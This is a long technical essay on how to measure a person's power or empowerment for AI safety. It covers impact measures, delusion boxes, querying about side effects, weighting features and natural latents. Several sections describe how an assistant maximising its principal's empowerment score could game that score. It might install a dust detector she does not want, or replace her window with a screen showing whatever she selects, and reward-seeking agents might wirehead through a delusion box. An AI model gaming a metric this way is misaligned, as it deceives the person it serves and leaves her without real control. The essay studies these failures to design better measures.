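Whether a loss of power shows up can depend on where we draw the boundary. Suppose the principal tells a household assistant to switch a lamp on or off, and it mishears one instruction in ten. If the boundary encloses only her, she has 0.531 bits of power. If it encloses both her and the assistant, their joint actions are the assistant's presses, and the pair has 1 bit. If the assistant then stops listening to her, her power falls to 0 while the pair's stays at 1 bit. The boundary therefore has to run between them when the purpose is to find out whether she still controls the assistant, although Abel and his co-authors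 call the choice of frame arbitrary.

If the skin is the default boundary for a human being, her actions are movements of her muscles and her observations are whatever reaches her senses, including the sight of her own hands. A prisoner in a bare cell can raise or bend each of ten fingers, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 visible patterns, or 10 bits. If she were in room A and could either show a pattern or press the switch, she would have 1,026 distinguishable results, and in room B she would have 1,027. The cell and the two rooms would all score about 10.00 bits. The modeller therefore has to leave out the fingers, a choice like the earlier one about whether to leave out the dust.

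A coarser interface avoids this problem but can hide real differences. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. In one experiment, the agent's sensor had 16 possible readings for the rough direction of the source, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the best set of moves. With short moves, the agent had 4 bits near the centre and 2.807 bits further out. With longer moves, all six starting places they tested reached 4 bits, the most that a sensor with 16 readings can convey. The measure could then no longer rank the places, even if they differed in what else the agent could do there.

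The list of actions causes fewer problems than the list of observations, because separately listing a second button that does exactly what the first does leaves the capacity unchanged.

Testing what a person can tell apart would help define her observations, but the results would change with practice, tiredness and the instruments she carries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the underlying difficulty with an imaginary agent called Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Emmy is made of the same pieces as everything around her, so she cannot treat herself as indivisible. People are made this way too, so an illness, a drug or another agent can change what they are able to perceive.

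An AI that maximises her score could take advantage of this. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can gain empowerment by moving to a better place or by changing its sensors and actuators. An assistant in room A could give the principal all four lamp settings, which would raise her score from 1 bit to 2. Installing the dust detector would raise it to 3, so the assistant would choose the detector even if she only wanted to read.

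### A screen that shows whatever she selects

Suppose the assistant replaces the principal's window with a screen that can show any of 16 views, from sunshine to snow, and a dial that selects among them. She has 4 bits, more than in room A with the dust detector, but she controls nothing outside. Klyubin and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which an agent in the dark can produce a flash of light. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes that see it, whether or not the flash is useful.

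The measure can also miss real power. A dying woman who signs a will decides who gets her house, but she scores 0 for that decision because nothing she observes afterwards depends on it.

Ring and Orseau formalize false displays in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. The box contains a function that turns the true observation into the one the agent receives, and the agent writes this function as part of each action. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

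They argue that three of the four kinds of agent they consider would use the box to deceive themselves. An agent that seeks reward would program the box to display the maximum reward at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would do this by the time it is two-thirds certain that the box exists. An agent with a goal would feed itself observations that satisfy the goal, and one that wants to predict its observations would make them predictable. The fourth kind seeks knowledge, and the best such agent would not use the box consistently, because doing so would cut it off from the more complex world behind the box.

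They don't consider an agent that maximises empowerment. If such an agent can write any observation it likes, its actions convey log₂|O| bits at every step, the most any environment could allow through the same interface. The box therefore gives the agent at least as much empowerment as real control does, and more wherever real control is imperfect. An assistant that maximises the principal's empowerment would have the same reason to give her a box.

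Controlling a screen is arguably a real kind of control, because the pictures are part of the world and someone who wants to look at snow can now do so. This is a fair defence of the measure as an account of perceivable influence, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether a person can still keep her house warm or see her friends.

A more practical reply relies on time and the other senses. If the principal selects "garden in flower" in March and finds no flowers when she goes outside in June, her choice in March had no influence on what she saw in June. Abel and colleagues' time windows can measure that influence. But somebody must choose the windows and decide that what she sees in the garden counts for more than what she sees on the screen. The reply also fails against a box that controls everything she perceives for as long as anyone measures.

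The idea of a knowledge-seeking agent suggests checking whether the principal can still learn anything. If her selections completely determine every observation, the trade-off leaves her with no plasticity over the same period, which might be a warning sign. But the mouse in the last room of its corridor has no plasticity either, and it really does control the light. A screen could also pass the test by alternating between showing her selections and showing random static.

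Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should value what its model implies about the environment instead of what it observes. The agent would then gain nothing by falsifying its observations. He acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but he thinks that agents with inaccurate models would run into simpler trouble first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting themselves.

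A measure of power based on this proposal would track how the principal's actions affect the modelled world behind the screen. The 16 views would then count only as pictures, and the dying woman's will would count as a decision about a house. But somebody has to specify what the model distinguishes, and the ranking of the two rooms again depends on whether the model includes the dust.

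## Measuring control over the features an overseer cares about

Some safety researchers think a useful measure of power should explicitly depend on the features of the world that an overseer cares about. An overseer is a person responsible for what an AI system does, who may or may not also be the principal. If someone has to decide whether a detail such as the dust counts, the obvious approach is to ask the people concerned.

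Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, came to this view by considering which changes would affect a neutral measure, one that treats all differences alike. Almost anything a machine does changes the spread of heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, none of which people care about, and she expected these changes to dominate such a measure. If the auxiliary goals in Turner's method were random utility functions, for example, most of the variation in utility would come from air molecules. Suppose the world consists of a million independent on-or-off details, and a random utility function draws each detail's weight from the same distribution. A lamp that is one of these details would account, on average, for a millionth of the variation.

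Turner replied that the version of his method meant for the real world evaluates the agent's observations instead of states, so different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves affect it. Krakovna had considered a similar remedy, in which an agent that can't perceive air molecules has, in effect, a coarser list of states, as people do. But she warned that things people care about, such as a poisonous gas in the room, can also be hard to perceive. An agent that perceives only what humans notice will ignore the gas along with the molecules. Sensors good enough to detect the gas may also register a lot that nobody cares about.

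In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna concluded that a useful, value-neutral measure of side effects is "probably not possible". She mentioned an example from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it. An agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, nobody minds, but if it was special, the loss may matter a great deal. A measure that ignores people's preferences about the water scores both spills the same.

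Krakovna suggested that preferences could enter a measure through the choice of representation, the weights on the options an agent can reach, or both. She was uncertain whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. She thought one advantage was that people could separately inspect the part of the reward that discourages side effects.

### A list of billions of variables

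Armstrong had earlier tried to manage with very little judgement about which features matter. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every quantity. Writing V for the complete list of values, the penalty for impact is

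R = max over v of |P(V = v | AI on) − P(V = v | AI off)|

The AI then maximises u − μR, where u measures success at its task and μ sets how much low impact matters. To give "AI off" a real probability, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

The variables serve as tripwires. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the billions of quantities, so individual variables, such as Io's rotation speed, don't have to matter to anyone. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, the stock exchange's closing numbers can be defined as the signal on a particular wire. Designers do have to leave out anything too directly connected with the AI being on, such as its own electricity consumption, but they can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

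This penalty depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose the AI is certain to change a lamp from off to bright. If the lamp is the only variable, R is 1. If the list also includes ten fair coin tosses that the AI doesn't affect, each combination of values has a probability of at most 1/1,024, so R falls to 1/1,024 even though the AI does the same thing.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one possibility. Using half the sum of all the differences, instead of the largest difference, would keep R at 1 in this example. But adding variables could then never lower R, and R would reach 1 for any AI once the listed variables were enough to tell for certain whether the AI is on, so somebody would still have to decide where the list stops.

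### Asking which features may change

A robot that can ask its user questions may need only a much shorter list. In the main example of *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It sorts the features of the office into three groups. Free features may change, locked features may not, and the user hasn't said whether unknown features may. The robot treats unknown features as locked until it learns otherwise. It then calculates the best plan that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

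Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the robot first discards those that no optimal plan would change. It finds the best plan assuming all unknown features may change, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then forbids changes to various combinations of those features, finds the best plan again, and repeats this until no new features appear. In the office, the fastest route dirties a carpet. If the robot must keep the carpet clean, its best plan is to move a box and open a door. If it can't move that box either, it would move another box, and if it can't move either box, it would walk around them and open the same door. None of these plans changes a third box or another door, so the robot needn't ask about them.

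The robot may then ask a single question about at most k of the remaining features. It chooses by minimax regret, which means it finds the most it could lose by asking each question instead of a better one, then picks the question with the smallest such loss. For example, suppose a route over the carpet takes 2 minutes, a route through the door takes 5, and a route that changes nothing takes 10. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. The robot then takes 10 minutes when it could have taken 5, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, a regret of 8, so it should ask about the carpet.

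Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. A greedy method, which builds its question by adding whatever looks best at each step, did well with short questions but fell behind as they grew longer. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

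Each feature gets a yes or a no, and the method doesn't add features up, so listing the dust in more detail can't make it outweigh the lamp. A more detailed list can still change what the robot does, because it can use up the robot's questions. Suppose the list has the left and right halves of the carpet as separate features. The robot now needs two permissions to cross the carpet but can ask for only one, so it asks about the door instead and takes 5 minutes, even if the user would gladly have let it cross the carpet. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are certain to have the same status and asking about only one of them.

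A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), considers a robot that starts without a safe plan. Its algorithm is designed to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

### Finding features that are missing from the list

Both papers assume a ready-made list of features and a user who can say which of them may change. Work from 2026 relaxes these assumptions and offers better ways to work out which features belong on the list. It doesn't replace the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues' robot will never knowingly change a listed feature without permission.

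People may fail to show that they care about a feature because they are busy with something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of somebody teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or merely wasn't attending to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

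exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is the total amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she really cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If the product is close to zero, they can't reveal which of the two is responsible.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulated behaviour in which a policy either pursues the feature or ignores it. A language model also estimates which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that asking these questions recovered people's preferences significantly better than asking random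 questions or passively collecting more demonstrations. The language model's estimate spares people irrelevant questions, but it could also stop the robot from asking a relevant one, such as whether dust matters when somebody is varnishing a table.

A robot can also learn a feature that nobody has defined for it. In earlier work, people taught such features by dragging the robot's arm from a place where the feature was strong to one where it was weak. But moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from everything nearby, so the correction doesn't show which object matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop instead. In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. None of their models learned from arm movements that only the laptop mattered, but when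 the laptop was moved, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. Two others did better on a conditional preference, to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, but they tended to mark too wide an area as dangerous. Designers still had to specify by hand whether an object was open, fragile or hot. Ngui and colleagues also generated the corrections themselves, and have not yet tested how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

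*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) needs even less from the overseer. An agent receives only one-bit warnings of danger and turns them into rules that an overseer can read and correct. One experiment used a grid world where the agent can push a box. After one round of experience, the agent produced a rule that certain cells are dangerous to enter from the north but safe to enter from the west. The rule doesn't mention the box, so it might fail if the box started somewhere else.

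### Giving each feature a weight

A list of features doesn't by itself determine how much power somebody has. If we counted every combination of features, the dust would again reverse the ranking of the rooms. Economists who study biodiversity have a similar problem, because counting species gives two kinds of rhinoceros the same diversity as a rhinoceros and a shark.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, propose counting attributes instead. The value of a set S is

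v(S) = Σ λ(f), over every feature f that at least one member of S has

where λ(f) is the weight of the feature, and never negative. Each feature counts once, however many members share it. In the example from their handbook chapter *Diversity*, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so a set containing both gets the weight of "mammal" only once. They mention the range of lifestyles open to a person as another thing one might want to measure, and note that the weights can represent the value of keeping options open.

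To apply this to power, let the members of S be the results that the principal can bring about. Give each lamp setting a weight of 1 and each position of the dust a weight of w. With two lamp settings and four positions of the dust in room A, and three settings and one position in room B, the scores are

room A: 2 + 4w

room B: 3 + w

Room A ranks higher exactly when w is greater than 1/3. Somebody who wants to read might set w at 0.1, which gives A 2.4 and B 3.1. Somebody varnishing a table might set it at 1, which gives A 6 and B 4.

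Duplicate outcomes no longer affect the score, which is an improvement on empowerment over states. If a modeller divides each of the four places into 100 smaller spots, room A has 800 outcomes instead of 8, but every spot on the shelf still has the feature "on the shelf", which counts once. The score stays at 2 + 4w unless someone gives the spots their own weights.

The weights are now the input that people can dispute. If the modeller gives each of the 400 spots a weight of w, room A's score rises to 2 + 400w. Dividing the old weights so that each spot gets w/100 also affects the comparison. Room A still scores 2 + 4w, but the dust in room B occupies only one spot, so B's score falls to 3 + w/100. The two rooms now tie at a value of w just above 1/4. At w = 0.3, this change alone moves A ahead of B.

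The formula also overstates power, because it counts features that the principal can't control. Room B gets w for dust that the principal can't move, and a cell with only one possible outcome would get 1 + w. Subtracting the value of a single outcome, which is 1 + w in each of these places, corrects this. The cell then scores 0, room A scores 1 + 3w and room B scores 2, so room A still ranks above room B only when w is greater than 1/3.

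Some people care about combinations of features. Suppose the dust in a room is on the table whenever the lamp is bright, and on the shelf whenever the lamp is off. The varnisher can have good light or a clean table but never both, yet she gets credit for each if the features are weighted separately. The formula allows a further weight for "bright light and a clean table", but the number of possible weights grows quickly. With n outcomes there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible features, because any nonempty set of outcomes could share a feature. Four lamp settings and four places for the dust make 16 outcomes and 65,535 possible weights.

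Nehring and Puppe reduce this number by assuming structure. If every relevant feature combines a set of lamp settings with a set of places for the dust, 225 weights remain. If each weight is also the product of a weight for the lamp and a weight for the dust, somebody has to supply only 30 numbers. Deciding whether these assumptions suit the varnisher also requires a judgement about what she values.

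One current way to estimate weights is to ask people to choose. *CRED* (2026) describes a robot that selects an environment where a person's answer should be most informative, generates two trajectories in it, asks which one she prefers, and updates its beliefs about the weights she gives to features. But these weights describe how much she likes what happens, which can differ from how much she values having an option. Someone who likes dim and amber light equally may think it hardly matters whether both are available.

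### Features that nobody listed

A weight of zero removes an unnecessary feature from the score, but no weight can correct for a feature missing from the list. If the list leaves out carbon monoxide, two rooms with the same lamp and dust get the same score even if one is filling with the gas.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) studies robots with this kind of gap in their models. A robot moving a box has no information about the rug in its path, so it may push the box across the rug and dirty it. The method of Zhang and colleagues would not prevent this, because the robot can't ask about a feature missing from its model and would treat the route as safe. The 2022 paper proposes two remedies, letting the robot learn from the user's feedback and altering the environment to prevent the damage. Feedback works well enough for a rug, which the user can clean, but it may come too late for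 a poisonous gas.

It is therefore safer to begin with a long list and let people give most of it little or no weight. But a long list takes more effort to go through, and an overseer who has never heard of carbon monoxide may wrongly give it a weight of zero. By contrast, Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of tripwires might detect a large disturbance that nobody thought to ask about.

### When overseers disagree

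Suppose two readers and a varnisher jointly oversee the assistant that will assign the principal to a room. The readers each set w at 0.1 and the varnisher sets it at 1. Averaging their scores gives room A 3.6 and room B 3.4, so the assistant chooses A, although two of the three overseers rank B higher.

This result depends on everyone giving a lamp setting a weight of exactly 1. If each person's weights are instead rescaled so that those for the four lamp settings and the four places for the dust add up to 1, the readers' scores are 0.545 for A and 0.705 for B, and the varnisher's are 0.75 and 0.5. The averages become 0.614 for A and 0.636 for B, and the assistant chooses B. Each person still gives light and dust the same relative importance. The two scales differ only in how much influence each person has, and asking people more questions about lamps won't reveal which scale is fair.

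Overseers could avoid weights by giving each person a veto, so that the assistant may change a feature only if everyone permits it. This extends the caution of Zhang and colleagues' robot to a group. It requires no common scale, but each additional veto makes it more likely that every plan is ruled out.

Nehring and Puppe's formula can also help describe the disagreement. Ammann and colleagues (2025) use it to measure how diverse a set of preferences is, with attributes such as which alternative a person ranks first. This could show that a group of overseers is too divided for an average to mean much, although someone would again have to choose the weights.

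### How much an impact measure has to know

In a discussion with Krakovna and Turner, Koen Holtman, another safety researcher, asked whether impact measures can do without "semantic structure", information about what things in the world are and how they matter to people. He imagined a vehicle that must run over one human, several pigeons or several cats. People have very particular views about such choices, and he doubted that adjusting a few constants in a formula based on lost options would reproduce them.

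Turner answered that impact measures have two purposes. One is to stop a highly capable AI from seizing power, and he thought a clean solution to this would need no semantic structure. The other is to prevent particular kinds of damage, such as broken vases or dead cats. Citing his own experiments, he thought one could go a long way towards this too without explicit structure. But he thought a full solution would need it, because some damage depends on what people value and some happens too far away to affect the agent's own options. If a vase breaks on the other side of the planet, the agent may be able to achieve just as much as before.

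Holtman was more doubtful about doing without such structure even for the first purpose. He thought the danger arises mainly when two or more powerful agents with different goals meet, so researchers need models that represent several agents and can compare their power. Turner thought it should be enough to keep the AI from gaining much power, without having it account for the power of others. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to protect a principal, because an AI that gains no power can still leave her with less, for instance by breaking the only lamp in a room the AI never uses.

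Krakovna wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but doubted that she could avoid it altogether. She hoped that an AI could learn much of it without explicit instruction, for example by observing how people have arranged their surroundings, and then use it to weight different states. Holtman replied that such a design may still take in a lot of structure indirectly. If the AI treats a press of a "do not like" button as a sign of bad impact, that one-bit signal reflects everything the owner knows and cares about when she decides to press the button.

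## Deriving the description from choices or from data

Krakovna hoped that an AI could learn, without much explicit instruction, which differences matter to people. A more ambitious hope is to compute the right description of the world, so that nobody has to pick one. Economists have shown how to derive a kind of state from a person's choices, and AI safety researchers have looked for variables that different observers' models of the same data must share. Neither group set out to measure human power, so the applications to rooms A and B are new to this report.

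### States derived from a ranking of menus

The economist David Kreps studied people who choose a menu today and one item from it later. Suppose the principal picks a room today and presses its switch tomorrow. If she knew that she would want bright light, a room with both off and bright settings would be worth the same to her as a room with only bright. So if she strictly prefers having both settings to having either one alone, she must be unsure which she will want. Her preference for flexibility therefore reveals something about the tastes she thinks she might have.

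Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this idea into a theorem. It applies to any finite list of options and puts three conditions on her ranking of menus:

- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding certain options to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains it also gains her nothing.

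One can then construct a finite set S of "subjective states", and a number U(b, s) for each option b in each state s, such that she prefers the menu x with the higher total

V(x) = Σ over s in S of (max over b in x of U(b, s))

A subjective state is a taste a person might have tomorrow, not a condition of the room. Suppose she prefers having both off and bright available to having only bright, and prefers having only bright to having only off. Two states are enough to represent this ranking. In the first, off is worth 1 and bright is worth 0, and in the second, off is worth 0 and bright is worth 2. Adding the value of the best available option in each state gives the three menus totals of 3, 2 and 1, which match her ranking.

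Apart from a constant factor, this formula is an average optimal value over equally likely reward functions, which here come from the principal's own ranking instead of a modeller's assumptions.

The derived states can ignore the dust without anyone deciding that they should. Let b and b′ be two options with the same lamp setting and different positions of the dust. If she would never give up anything to choose where the dust goes, then having both options is worth as much to her as having b alone, and as much as having b′ alone. So

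Σ max(U(b, s), U(b′, s)) = Σ U(b, s) = Σ U(b′, s)

The larger of two numbers is never below either of them, so these sums can be equal only if U(b, s) = U(b′, s) in every state. No derived state then separates the two positions of the dust, so Room A's eight options are worth as much as two, and listing the dust more finely doesn't change this. Somebody varnishing a table would prefer to keep the dust off it, so at least one of her states would separate the positions. A person's choices thus provide the information about readers and varnishers that the standard formulas lack.

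However, the theorem gives little help in deciding between the rooms. It starts from the principal's complete ranking of menus, which already includes whether she prefers room A's menu or room B's, and V reproduces that preference. We could learn something new only if we estimated U from some of her choices and used it to predict others.

Formulas other than the sum also fit her choices. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that any ranking in which a menu is at least as good as its parts also fits a person who expects the worst, valuing each menu by its best option in the subjective state least favourable to it. The same choices can therefore look like an average over tastes or like a guarantee of the kind Oberman prefers.

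The argument about the dust fails for this pessimistic formula. We can create one state for each menu y, in which every option in y is worth what she thinks y is worth, and every other option is worth as much as the best menu. The worst state for any menu is then its own, which gives the right value. But the state for "off, with the dust on the shelf" treats the shelf differently from the table, even if she doesn't care where the dust is. Gorno and Natenzon characterise the smallest set of states that their formula needs, which is one way to limit such unnecessary distinctions.

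### Using lotteries to make the states unique

Even with the sum, very different sets of states can represent the same ranking. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) illustrates this with a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. The numbers below are from a version of that example adapted to the three lamp settings in room B.

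| Possible taste | Off | Dim | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first taste | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set 1, second taste | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set 1, third taste | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set 2, first taste | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set 2, second taste | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Set 2, third taste | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under set 1, menus with one, two and three settings total 1, 2 and 3. Under set 2, they total 3, 5 and 6. Every menu ranks by its length under both sets, although the sets have no taste in common, so her choices between menus of lamp settings can't show which set is hers.

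Dekel and his co-authors solve this by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose she has a menu of two coin tosses, one between off and amber and the other between dim and amber, and we add a third between off and dim. If set 1 is right, the third toss gains her nothing, because in each state one of the original two is at least as good. If set 2 is right, it raises her total from 4 to 4.5, because she might come to like off best and amber least. We can therefore tell the two sets apart by checking whether she would give up anything for the third toss.

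Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of possible tastes is essentially unique if each taste values a lottery by its expected utility. Such a representation requires the person choosing to be indifferent to the extra option of randomising among the items on a menu. In a later corrigendum with Todd Sarver, they found that two of their representations needed stronger conditions than they had stated, and they supplied those conditions. One of the two adds up values, as Kreps's does.

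Choices do not uniquely determine how likely each taste is. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 10% chance that she will want amber light, which would then be worth 10 to her. Amber adds 1 to her expected value, just as it would if the chance were 50% and the light were worth 2. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs about them. This does not affect V, which depends only on the product of probability and value, but Heitzig and Potham's weighted count of goals requires the probability of each goal by itself.

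To recover the probabilities, Sadowski's 2013 paper, *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets the chooser's ranking of menus depend on external conditions that give her information, such as whether it is winter. It shows that her beliefs are unique exactly when her choices satisfy a condition on how these external conditions affect her ranking. However, this approach again requires someone to write a list of states. Ahn and Sarver avoid that in *Preference for flexibility and random choice* by also observing what she later picks from each menu. Their main result identifies when the tastes she anticipated match those she later acts on, and in that case it also recovers the probabilities. An assistant could use their test to check whether a principal's choice of rooms predicts well what she will want once inside.

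### What choices cannot reveal

Somebody still has to describe the menus. If the experimenter offers "off" and "bright" without mentioning dust, the principal's choices cannot reveal that she cares about it. Listing the dust does no harm if she is indifferent to it, which suggests using a long list, but the number of menus grows quickly. The 16 combinations of lamp and dust alone make 65,535 menus, far more than anyone could rank.

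People can also fail to notice things that affect them. A principal who has never heard of carbon monoxide won't pay for a vent that removes it. The derivation can partly compensate for this. Dekel and colleagues had in mind people who know that they can't list everything that might happen, and their method requires the modeller to supply only the possible actions. If the principal suspects that something could go wrong, she may pay for a door that opens from the inside. Her choices then imply a state in which she wants to leave, even though neither she nor the experimenter could say why. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such a person foresees these tastes or only acts as if she did. Either way, the door has value in the derived state but the vent doesn't.

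Her wishes may adapt to what is available. After ten years in room A, she may no longer want dim or amber light. An assistant could then remove these settings from every other room without reducing any value derived from her choices. This kind of problem is one reason Sen's capability approach does not rely on how satisfied people are. Using the ranking she had before the assistant arrived would reveal the loss, but it would also leave out any change of mind unrelated to the assistant.

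A more basic problem is that people place zero or negative value on some of their power. As with Heitzig and Potham's weighted count, a lamp stuck on bright scores as high as a working one if the principal is sure to want bright light. She may even prefer a lamp that she can't turn on after midnight, because she otherwise stays up too late. Dekel and colleagues allow for such cases by dropping the condition that a menu is at least as good as its parts. This makes theirs a better theory of choice, but V then goes up when she can no longer turn on the lamp after midnight. A measure of power should record a loss there, even if she welcomes it.

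### Variables that two observers must share

A description derived from data doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when the concepts in one observer's model must also appear in another's. Their observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a set of observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are variables they infer rather than observe.

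Latent variables don't generally have such a guarantee. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines the common factor model, one of the simplest latent variable models. Even after a modeller knows the number of factors and has resolved the other known ambiguities, the data don't fully determine the factors' values.

Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

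- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so anything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose somebody sets a lamp to off or bright, with equal chance. One camera records the lamp and a speck of dust in the east half of the room, and another records the lamp and a different speck in the west half. Each speck is equally likely to be in any of four places, independently of the other speck and the lamp. Each recording then contains 3 bits of information, and the two share only the 1 bit about the lamp. We can learn the lamp setting from either recording, and once we know it, neither recording helps us predict the other. The lamp setting is therefore a natural latent, and the positions of the specks are not part of it, however finely the cameras record them.

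Alice might use the lamp setting as her latent variable, while Bob uses the lamp setting together with the position of the east speck. Both variables satisfy mediation. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out Alice's, but not the reverse.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is always a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two recordings are independent, but Alice's variable can still be read from either, and the two readings always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

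They also prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, or all of X₂. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of each recording alone, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural latents for the same pair of recordings can therefore differ only in their labels.

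This approach deals well with Krakovna's worry about air molecules. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate its temperature precisely from a small pocket, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one pocket give us almost no information about those in a distant one. We therefore expect the natural latent to be the temperature, without the positions of the molecules. If carbon monoxide has also mixed evenly through the room and we are unsure how much there is, its concentration should be part of the latent too, even if nobody present has heard of the gas. The method would then pick out a danger that a description derived from a person's choices had left out, although it couldn't show that the gas matters more than the humidity.

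### Dividing the observations differently

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob agree on which observations to use and how to divide them, and this choice can determine whether the dust counts.

Suppose the two specks of dust in the earlier room never move, but somebody resets the lamp at random between morning and evening. If we compare the east half of the room with the west half at a single moment, the natural latent is the lamp setting. If we compare the whole room in the morning with the whole room in the evening, the natural latent is the positions of the specks, because the two recordings have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, where a process loses most of the information about its earlier state over time and the natural latent is whatever information it preserves.

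The same choice can reverse the ranking of rooms A and B. Suppose we calculate empowerment using the natural latent's values as the outcomes, with data that cover every result of the principal's press. Two cameras watch each room. If both show the lamp but only one shows the dust, room A's latent has two values and the principal has 1 bit of empowerment there, compared with 1.585 bits in room B. If somebody turns the other camera to show the same dust, the latent has eight values and her empowerment in A rises to 3 bits, even though the modeller's camera, unlike a dust detector of her own, gives her no new ability.

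The redundancy condition also discards anything that appears in only one observation. If her medicine is in a drawer that only one camera can see, the natural latent leaves it out. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) is an introduction to Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which allows separate latent variables for different groups of observations. This could restore the medicine, but it would also restore the specks of dust.

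Data also don't show what the principal could do but never does, which is part of her power. If she has left the lamp on bright every day, its setting is constant in the data and drops out of the natural latent, although she could turn the lamp off at any time. Having somebody try every setting would fix this for a lamp, but that is not an option for a fire alarm or a right to sue.

Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions. An AI that understands chemistry better than its overseer may give different probabilities to some observations, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. Wentworth and Lorell allow for disagreement about other observations, so the AI and its overseer could still look for shared variables where their predictions match. That might help them make sure they mean the same thing by "the lamp is on".

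### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observations X₁ and X₂ have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, with X₁ and X₂ independent given that shared value.

Any set of variables has a largest common part, the most detailed variable that each of them determines by itself. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) notes that it is unique apart from relabelling. However, it may be empty. Suppose two light meters each misread the lamp one time in ten, independently of each other. Their readings share 0.320 bits of information. But every combination of readings can occur, so a function of one reading can always equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant. The common part therefore contains 0 bits.

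One could instead look for the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, measuring size by how much the variable reveals about the two readings. For this pair, that variable is the true lamp setting, at 0.742 bits. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that the largest common part and the smallest mediating variable coincide exactly when the common part accounts for all the dependence between the observations. In that case, the common part is a natural latent. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that finding the smallest mediating variable is NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Some cases, including this one, are easy.

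Real observations are noisy, so approximate results matter more than exact ones. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits, and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within ε₂ bits for each part of the data, then someone who knows Bob's variable is uncertain about Alice's by at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

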